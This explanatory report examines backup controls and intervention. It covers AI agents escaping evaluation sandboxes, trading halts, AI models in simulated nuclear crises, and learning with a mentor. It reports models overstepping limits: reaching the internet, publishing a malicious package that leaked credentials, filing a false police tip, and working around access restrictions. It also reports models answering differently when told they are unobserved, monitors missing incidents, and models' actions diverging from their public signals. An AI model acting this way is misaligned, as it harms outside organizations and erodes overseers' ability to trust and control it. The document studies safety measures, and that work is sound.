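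A model's own account can be too unreliable for a monitor even when the model conceals nothing. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said that the answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the task policy's description of the world can repeat the policy's mistakes.

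### Months without a takeover

The exercises left plenty of time for a backup to act. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and decided to upload a malicious package by about action 70, but it did not publish a package that outside systems installed until around action 1,400. This run would have a very large safety margin by Sha and colleagues' measure, which counts the hazardous states before an accident, but no monitor used that margin to intervene.

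Anthropic discovered the incidents only because of a disclosure by OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 23, Anthropic started to review its own tests and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

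The first review covered 141,006 runs but missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. A broader search then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

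### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In another incident, which involved no false belief about a simulation, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police information about unsolved killings. The model submitted a tip about one of the cases. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

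| Stage | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Action | July 18 | The model submits the tip |
| Detection | By October 7 | Anthropic learns of the tip; the police are still unaware of it |
| Notification | October 7 | Anthropic tells the police |
| Repair | After October 7 | The police find the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirm that it never reached them |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date of the notice, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes what the police found. For 81 days, the police could not have corrected the record because they did not know anything was wrong. There was little to repair, more because of the site's spam label than because of any safeguard at Anthropic. If the tip had reached a detective in July, a warning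 in October would have come too late to save the hours spent on it.

The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the others, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data behind a restriction or got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of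 stopping.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents. This is plausible for the tip, because no investigator received it. Outsiders cannot easily check the assessment of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details to protect their systems. The assessment also describes how the cases turned out, and a similar false tip could have turned out worse if it had not been labeled as spam.

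### Similar incidents elsewhere

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). As in Anthropic's four incidents, the companies harmed were not part of the test. Including the incident OpenAI disclosed, four major developers had such incidents within a few months, so one contractor's misconfiguration cannot be the whole problem.

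The choice of remedy also depends on how the models got out of the test. Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, which a careful inspection could have found. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability that an inspection for open connections would not have revealed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The tests had no misconfiguration that could have been corrected to prevent this. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

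### What disconnecting an agent can do

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Disconnection is a strong backup policy for preventing new actions because it works regardless of what the agent believes and doesn't require predicting what the agent would have done next. Unlike an agent halfway through moving a database, a test agent also has a natural safe state, because nobody depends on it to finish.

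Disconnection does not undo actions that have already affected the outside world. In the notation used for rollback, the operator can reset the test machines, m, but w now includes a published package, copied data and a tip in a police database. If Anthropic had disconnected Mythos 5 the moment its package appeared on PyPI, the model could not have used the stolen credentials, but other computers would still have installed the package until PyPI removed it about an hour later. Removing the package prevented new installations but did nothing for the systems that had already run the code. The security company whose credentials leaked would still have had to replace them.

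Disconnecting an agent earlier leaves less harm to repair. Cutting the connection at action 30 would have prevented all the known outside harm from this run. Cutting it after publication could have prevented only part of that harm, and in July the disconnection came too late to prevent any.

Disconnecting agents also has drawbacks for the developer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and some training. Tests without live access may also be less realistic, so they could miss behavior that appears only when an agent works on the real web.

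### Which requirements failed

In the four cybersecurity incidents, the dynamics model failed first because it left out the internet. Verifying every connection before a test would address this directly, as would telling the AI model accurately what it could access. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that want to run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also changed the models, but better models are only a partial remedy. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret.

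The takeover came too late in all four incidents and in the Philadelphia case. A remedy has to check actions during the run, when blocking them can still prevent harm. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably detect the behavior in the four incidents, and that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it ran the tests.

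A monitor also has to do more than remind the agent of the rules, because a reminder can lose its effect within a few turns. Researchers inserted a message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message. A backup that takes control does not rely on the agent continuing to follow an instruction.

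The authority to intervene was only partly lacking. Anthropic could stop its own tests, and did so within a day of starting to look. But the Opus 4.6 agent had no working way to abort, and Anthropic could not remove a package from PyPI or a tip from a police website. Each test needs a working stop command and a network block outside the machines that the agent can control. OpenAI's incident is a reason to have more than one such barrier. When a test affects other people's systems, the developer can only arrange to notify the owners quickly, so that they can use their own authority sooner.

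Nobody had adequately specified what counted as failure, either. The prompts in the four cybersecurity incidents did not say which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Haiku was told to perform tasks on random web pages, but not which forms it must not submit. Because no one can list every harmful form on the web, a developer can instead list the few sites where an agent may submit forms freely and require human approval for the rest. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, messaging outsiders is already among the actions that an agent should never take on its own. Developers could test how agents fill in forms on copies of websites, which can record a false tip without sending it to the police.

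## Trading halts and military stand-downs

Disconnecting a test agent is usually harmless because nobody depends on it and nobody gains when it stops. In markets and military crises, other people respond to the backup even if the agent never does, so the backup has to be safe after they adjust to it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that its staff could not stop in time. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

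Knight's order router was a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order had been filled, and did not test the old code again. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting how many had already been filled.

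The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it did not own them and would lose money if their prices rose.

Knight had warnings but no automatic monitor. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted almost at once. Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

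The staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This left Power Peg on all eight servers, and customers' orders began to trigger it on those seven too. The old software had been harmless only while no incoming order used the switch that activated Power Peg. By August 1 orders were using it, so going back to the old software was no longer safe.

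Stopping the router prevented new trades but left Knight with $6.65 billion of positions, including both shares it owned and shares it had sold short. Its trading had also distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Closing such positions means trading in the opposite direction, often at worse prices. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the positions' value.

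A trading firm's safe set therefore has to exclude large unwanted positions, and the backup policy needs a way to sell them as well as a stop button. A position limit keeps the cost of stopping within what the firm can bear. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits before they reach the market. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule applies however the orders originate, so a broker that connects an AI trading agent to an exchange needs the same controls.

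### The five-second pause in the flash crash

In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Selling was heaviest in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the final official report. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of the contracts. Investors with a lasting reason to sell sold about 80,000 in total, while those with a lasting reason to buy bought only about 50,000.

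At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard exists to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

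After the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price rose even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, which suggests that the immediate problem was a shortage of buyers, and that even a few seconds could relieve it. But the pause came at the exact low of the day, and one event is not enough to tell whether prices would have started rising without it.

The pause applied only to futures. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the US exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, about 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, some to one cent. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading in the whole market after a large fall, was also in force, but it was not triggered that afternoon because it required a 10% drop in the Dow Jones index, which fell only about 9%.

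Traders have little reason to fear a five-second pause because it only briefly stops them from selling, whereas China's circuit breaker could stop them until the next day.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after sharp falls in share prices the year before. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, and again on January 7:

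| | January 4 | January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | About 13:34 | 9:58 |

Most of these times come from HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) and the HKEX notices of January 7, in which Hong Kong's exchange told its own users about the halts. The market opened at 9:30 on January 7, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

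Deng Ge, a spokesman for the regulator, said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts and investors thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. Both explanations can be true, because a circuit breaker can speed up a fall that began for other reasons. When trading resumed after the 5% halt, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

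### The magnet effect

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the pull that a trading halt can exert on prices before it happens. It works as follows:

1. Bad news brings the price closer to the threshold.
2. Some shareholders have borrowed money to invest or may need cash soon. They worry that a halt will stop them from selling.
3. They sell immediately, although they would have kept their shares if they had been sure the market would stay open.
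4. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold.
5. The remaining shareholders see that a halt has become more likely, and more of them sell.

In this case, the backup helps cause the emergency it was designed to handle. How a market behaves depends on the backup policy β that people expect, so the dynamics model has to be N_β(s, a). Engineers who estimate the model from data that predate the backup will get it wrong, even if the data are perfect. For a car, the model can remain N(s, a), because an obstacle stays where it is whether or not the car has emergency brakes.

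### A market with an optimist and a pessimist

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that this can happen without panic or irrational herding. Their model covers one trading day in a market with a single stock, which pays a dividend D at the end of the day, at time T. During the day, news changes the expected dividend according to

dD = μD dt + σD dZ,

where μ is its average growth, σ its volatility and dZ a random shock. Investor A knows the true growth rate μ. Investor B believes that it is μ + δ, and in the basic case δ is negative, so B is a pessimist. Both want to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth at the end of the day, which makes any risk of losing everything unacceptable. The circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day if the price S falls to (1 − α) times its opening value.

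Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the stock is worth to investors A and B, weighted by their wealth. A borrows from B to buy extra stock and can sell quickly if the price falls.

If the market is about to close, A can no longer do this. The stock might lose almost all its value before A could sell, so A must repay the loan first and hold no more stock than A's own money can buy. B then has to hold the rest. The price must fall until B is willing to do so, even if B owns only a small part of the total wealth. At the moment of closing, the price is therefore

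S = min(S_A, S_B),

where S_A and S_B are the prices that the stock would have if all investors were like A or like B.

Chen and colleagues chose σ = 3%, α = 5% and δ = −2%, and gave A 90% of the wealth at the start. Suppose the price nears the threshold a quarter of the way through the day. If the stock is worth 1 to A, it is worth about e^(−0.02 × 0.75) = 0.985 to B. By then, A's losses on borrowed money have reduced A's share of the wealth to roughly 80%. In a market that stays open, the price would be

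1 / (0.8/1 + 0.2/0.985) = 0.997.

If the market closes, the price is 0.985, about 1.2% lower, even though nothing about the company has changed.

Investors anticipate this, so the price starts to fall before the market closes. Each piece of bad news lowers the expected dividend and makes closure more likely. As a result, the price reacts more strongly to news as it approaches the threshold. In the model, volatility rises to 6% at the threshold, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches only 4.5%, because a closure would then be shorter.

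Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the amount by which a circuit breaker raises the probability that the price will reach its threshold within a given time, such as ten minutes. The increase is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, grows as the price approaches, and disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly reach the threshold even without a circuit breaker. Regulators who choose a threshold using data from before the circuit breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will halt trading.

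The result depends on the assumptions. If the market also has plenty of safe bonds, and the optimist is rich enough to own all the stock without borrowing, the circuit breaker can raise the price and reduce volatility. Even in the basic model, the circuit breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely, which can spare some investors from forced sales. Halts tend to come out better in models where traders lack information, as the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes, because a pause gives people time to find out what is happening.

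### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

The clearest evidence for the effect comes from markets with tight thresholds. On October 27, 1997, US exchanges halted trading for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 4.54%. When trading resumed, the index fell quickly and within 24 minutes reached the level that closed the market for the day. The exchanges' report says that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the threat of an early close may have added to the selling.

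*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined the daily price ceilings on individual stocks in China. By one measure, the ceilings pulled prices toward them six times as strongly when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold. This result comes from a small group of stocks that hit their ceilings while the overall market was collapsing. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of January 4 and 7 delayed the market's adjustment to a new price level and contributed to volatility.

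A later version of the work by Chen and colleagues used trading data for E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market moved toward the nearest threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer the market got. This matches the model, but the market comes near a threshold only on very bad days, when there are other reasons for prices to be volatile, so the pattern cannot prove that the circuit breaker caused the increases.

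The best evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 led to four trading halts in the US within ten days. Under US rules, the market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On March 11, the index fell 6.07% and then rebounded without reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached 13%. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold because the market has never come close to it under these rules.

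This evidence is more informative about the 13% threshold than the 7% one. A fall that continues after a halt does not show whether traders had rushed to sell before it. In three of the four cases, the index had fallen 7% within six minutes of the opening (one second on March 16), which left very little time for a rush. The market approached the threshold slowly only on March 18, over about two hours. The exchanges were also assessing their own rules, with advice from large trading firms.

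Research by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts. This is more direct evidence against a rush to sell, although it also comes from the exchanges' side. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped.

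The findings from the two countries are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on what traders stand to lose. An American trader caught by the 7% halt waits 15 minutes, and the threshold that closes the market is another 13 percentage points away. In China, the closing threshold was two points beyond the first halt, and the market normally moves more. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt based on volatility instead of price also has a weaker magnet effect.

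### Escalation at machine speed

An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but in a conflict between states, each side has to decide whether to use its own backup controller while the other watches.

Automated systems could make a crisis escalate faster than people can intervene. Suppose one country's system detects that a rival has moved missile launchers and raises the alert level of its own forces. The rival's system detects this and raises its side's alert level too. Each response may be reasonable given what the other side just did. If a response takes ten seconds and commanders review the situation every five minutes, the two systems can respond to each other 30 times between reviews. The braking car example had the same problem in the half-second between checks, but the obstacle there did not react to the car.

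Payne's study, described below, cites Paul Scharre's warning that algorithms may outpace human deliberation and James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signals that deterrence relies on. Others expect AI to have less effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the relative AI capabilities of two states are unlikely to affect how much risk of escalation they perceive. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* expects AI to matter mainly by changing how people think about a crisis, not by making launch decisions.

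States may also have a reason to do without a backup. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when backed by an automated system, because humans have less control. A rival that believes nobody can call off the retaliation may not risk provoking it. A state seeking to deter rivals could therefore gain from weakening a safeguard that would save both sides after a false alarm.

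### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios were about the credibility of an alliance, and others about scarce resources or the survival of a regime. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

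In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 actions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action to represent an accident. The opponent saw the action but was not told that it was accidental.

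| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

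GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to a backup policy. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four games.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when the game had a deadline. In one game against Gemini, it was restrained for 18 turns. On the 18th, it threatened to escalate but took a mild action. Gemini noted this pattern of empty threats and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces in the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's accident rule turned into full strategic nuclear war. Its restraint had encouraged Gemini to press harder and then made Gemini overconfident. A stand-down rule that applies only until defeat seems certain could mislead a real opponent in the same way.

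*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 46 accidents in the 21 games and objected that the totals for each model included them. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars were accidents, as Payne acknowledges, and Gemini made the only deliberate choice to start one. The table therefore overstates how far GPT-5.2 was willing to go, although the actions it chose in those two turns were already extreme.

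Another critic, in *Trigger-Happy AI?*, argued that the models were just following the rules of a zero-sum game. This objection is harder to answer, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so making concessions helped the opponent win. A real leader who backs down may lose territory or reputation but avoids the country's destruction. The study also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have conceded under the same rules. But Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

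Media coverage often focused on a figure of 95%, which refers to nuclear threats, not attacks, as King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) makes clear. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, and the win rates are based on as few as four games. Such a model also would not control real weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne is concerned that militaries already use AI to advise decision-makers. An adviser that never suggests a concession could make human leaders less likely to consider one.

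### When the rival knows the rule

A simple calculation shows why a known stand-down rule changes an opponent's choices. Suppose a state can press its rival, for instance by moving troops into a disputed area. If the rival stands down, the state gains 1. If the rival retaliates, the state loses 10. Let q be the probability of retaliation. The expected value of pressing is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q.

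If the rival always stands down, q is 0 and pressing gains 1 every time. If the rival retaliates half the time, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, so a state that cares only about expected value will not press. Pressing and not pressing are equally good at q = 1/11, or about 9%. A backup policy that always stands down therefore makes pressing a certain gain instead of a bad gamble, and the other side can press as often as it likes.

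A side that has stood down is therefore not necessarily in a safe set. Standing down may be safe if the rival does not know the stand-down rule or does not want to exploit it. If the rival responds by advancing, the defender's position can keep getting worse until it faces a loss it will not accept.

Retaliating more often is also risky, because some apparent attacks are accidents. In Payne's simulation, accidents affected about 7% of actions. If a rival makes 100 moves and seven are accidents, a system that retaliates with a probability of 10% has a 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% chance of retaliating for at least one accident. A system that always stands down has no chance of doing so. As long as the system cannot tell accidents from deliberate attacks, no value of q fully protects against both deliberate pressure and accidental war.

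Keeping the rule secret does not clearly help either. Gemini was the least predictable model in Payne's games and won only a third of them. In a real crisis, uncertainty about how a system will respond may deter an opponent or lead it to strike first.

### Pauses that bind both sides

The calculation assumes that only one side stands down. If both sides stop at the same time, neither can advance while the other is unable to respond. A crisis hotline can help them agree on such a pause, and it lets a side that has caused an accident say so before the other retaliates. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such a hotline.

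Market halts show that a mutual pause requires close coordination. On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%, and kept the line open until trading resumed. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading together. CME was the weak point because it had to halt its futures by hand after hearing the announcement. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that had reached the system after the halts began.

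Traders accept trading halts because they apply to everyone and because an exchange can cancel a trade that breaks them. States cannot undo an attack made during a ceasefire, so each has to be able to detect a violation quickly and punish it. If a violator gains 1 when undetected and loses 10 when detected, and the probability of detection is p, the expected value of a violation is 1 − 11p, which is negative when p is above about 9%. This is the same calculation as before, but the threat now applies only to violations of an agreed pause, so neither side has to threaten retaliation for every ambiguous move.

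The threshold would be higher if cheating could gain more. A surprise attack that destroyed the other side's ability to respond might be worth far more than 1 and reduce the penalty for being caught. Both sides therefore need enough forces that could survive a violation of the pause, and ways to observe each other's conduct. Messages alone would be a weak basis for trust, since the models' actions in Payne's games matched their public signals only about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was reliable when little was at stake but usually went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear.

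## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

The rule for a backup controller requires knowing which states are recoverable and what each action can lead to. An agent in an unfamiliar setting may know neither and have to learn both while acting. Agents usually learn by trial and error, which fails if one of the errors is permanent. Several groups have worked out what a learner can still guarantee in that situation, and most of their results depend on the learner being able to ask someone for help.

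### Two unlabeled doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two unlabeled doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point in every later round. The other leads to a room with no exit, where it earns nothing. In world A the good room is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has gone through a door, when it is too late to use that knowledge.

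Let p be the probability that the agent picks the left door. It suffers a permanent loss with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the probability of loss is 50% or more. A cleverer agent does no better because it has no evidence about which world it is in. If the agent can wait outside, it is safe but earns nothing in either world.

A monitor would not help. If it has to allow for both worlds, then for either door N(s, a) includes the room with no exit, so the monitor blocks both doors. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can learn the correct behavior in both. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent starts afresh after each attempt or can get from any state to any other, but neither assumption is true of surgery.

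A person who knows the building could solve the problem by opening the right door once while the agent watches. If the agent meets a new pair of doors every day, and no two pairs are quite alike, the number of questions it needs to ask is less obvious.

### A product of chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces a new situation in each round. It can choose an action itself or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The researchers count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error.

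Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance that action y in situation x avoids a catastrophe in round t, if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

Multiplying the chances of staying safe in each round shows how small risks accumulate, which an average hides. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare. Plaut and colleagues want the total risk to shrink, so they define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's and require it to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

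The agent never observes μ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

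### Why asking too rarely can be fatal

In general, no algorithm can achieve both goals. If an agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, there is always some setting in which its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even though the mentor there is perfectly safe. The proof constructs such a setting:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range has f equal sections.
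2. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. A coin toss decides which, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.
3. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Local generalization allows no steeper rise.
4. The number of sections is much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than T.

The agent never asks a question in most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections then go without a question, and the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

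### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The mentor in this proof may follow any pattern. The positive result rules that out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers.

One example is the class of surgeons who each operate whenever a tumor is larger than their own cutoff. Depending on the cutoff, a surgeon may or may not operate on a given tumor. No surgeon in the class would operate on the smaller of two tumors and leave the larger, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. The result also requires some randomness in the situations. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

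The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent queries the mentor at random moments so that this learning continues. The second part is a familiarity test. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor took the proposed action in an earlier, similar situation. If there is no such situation within a set distance of the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

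Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. For longer tasks, the algorithm uses a smaller distance in this test, which brings the total added risk toward zero, while the share of rounds with questions still approaches zero. If a single number describes each situation, regret over T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows roughly like T^(5/6).

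The familiarity test replaces the monitor's usual check, N(s, a) ⊆ R. It checks only whether the mentor did the same thing in a similar situation, so nobody has to write down which states are recoverable or predict what an action will do.

### Earning reward in an irreversible world

An agent could avoid catastrophe by never going through either door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which states come next.

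They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting point. Some other definitions of regret measure only whether the agent does as well as possible from where it is now. Under those definitions, an agent in the room with no exit has no regret because all its actions are equally useless, even though it falls another point behind the mentor in every remaining round.

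The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. Suppose the agent acts for 100 million rounds, one number describes each state, and L is 1.

1. *Fewer answers.* Take a learner that would make at most 5 mistakes if it saw the mentor's action after every round. Now show it the mentor's action in only 1% of rounds, chosen at random. The expected number of mistakes rises by a factor of at most 100, to 500.
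2. *Smaller mistakes.* Add a familiarity test with a distance of 0.0001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05.
3. *From risk to reward.* Leaving the mentor's course can cost at most the reward from all the remaining rounds. A total added risk of 5% therefore costs, on average, at most about 5% of the 100 million points available.

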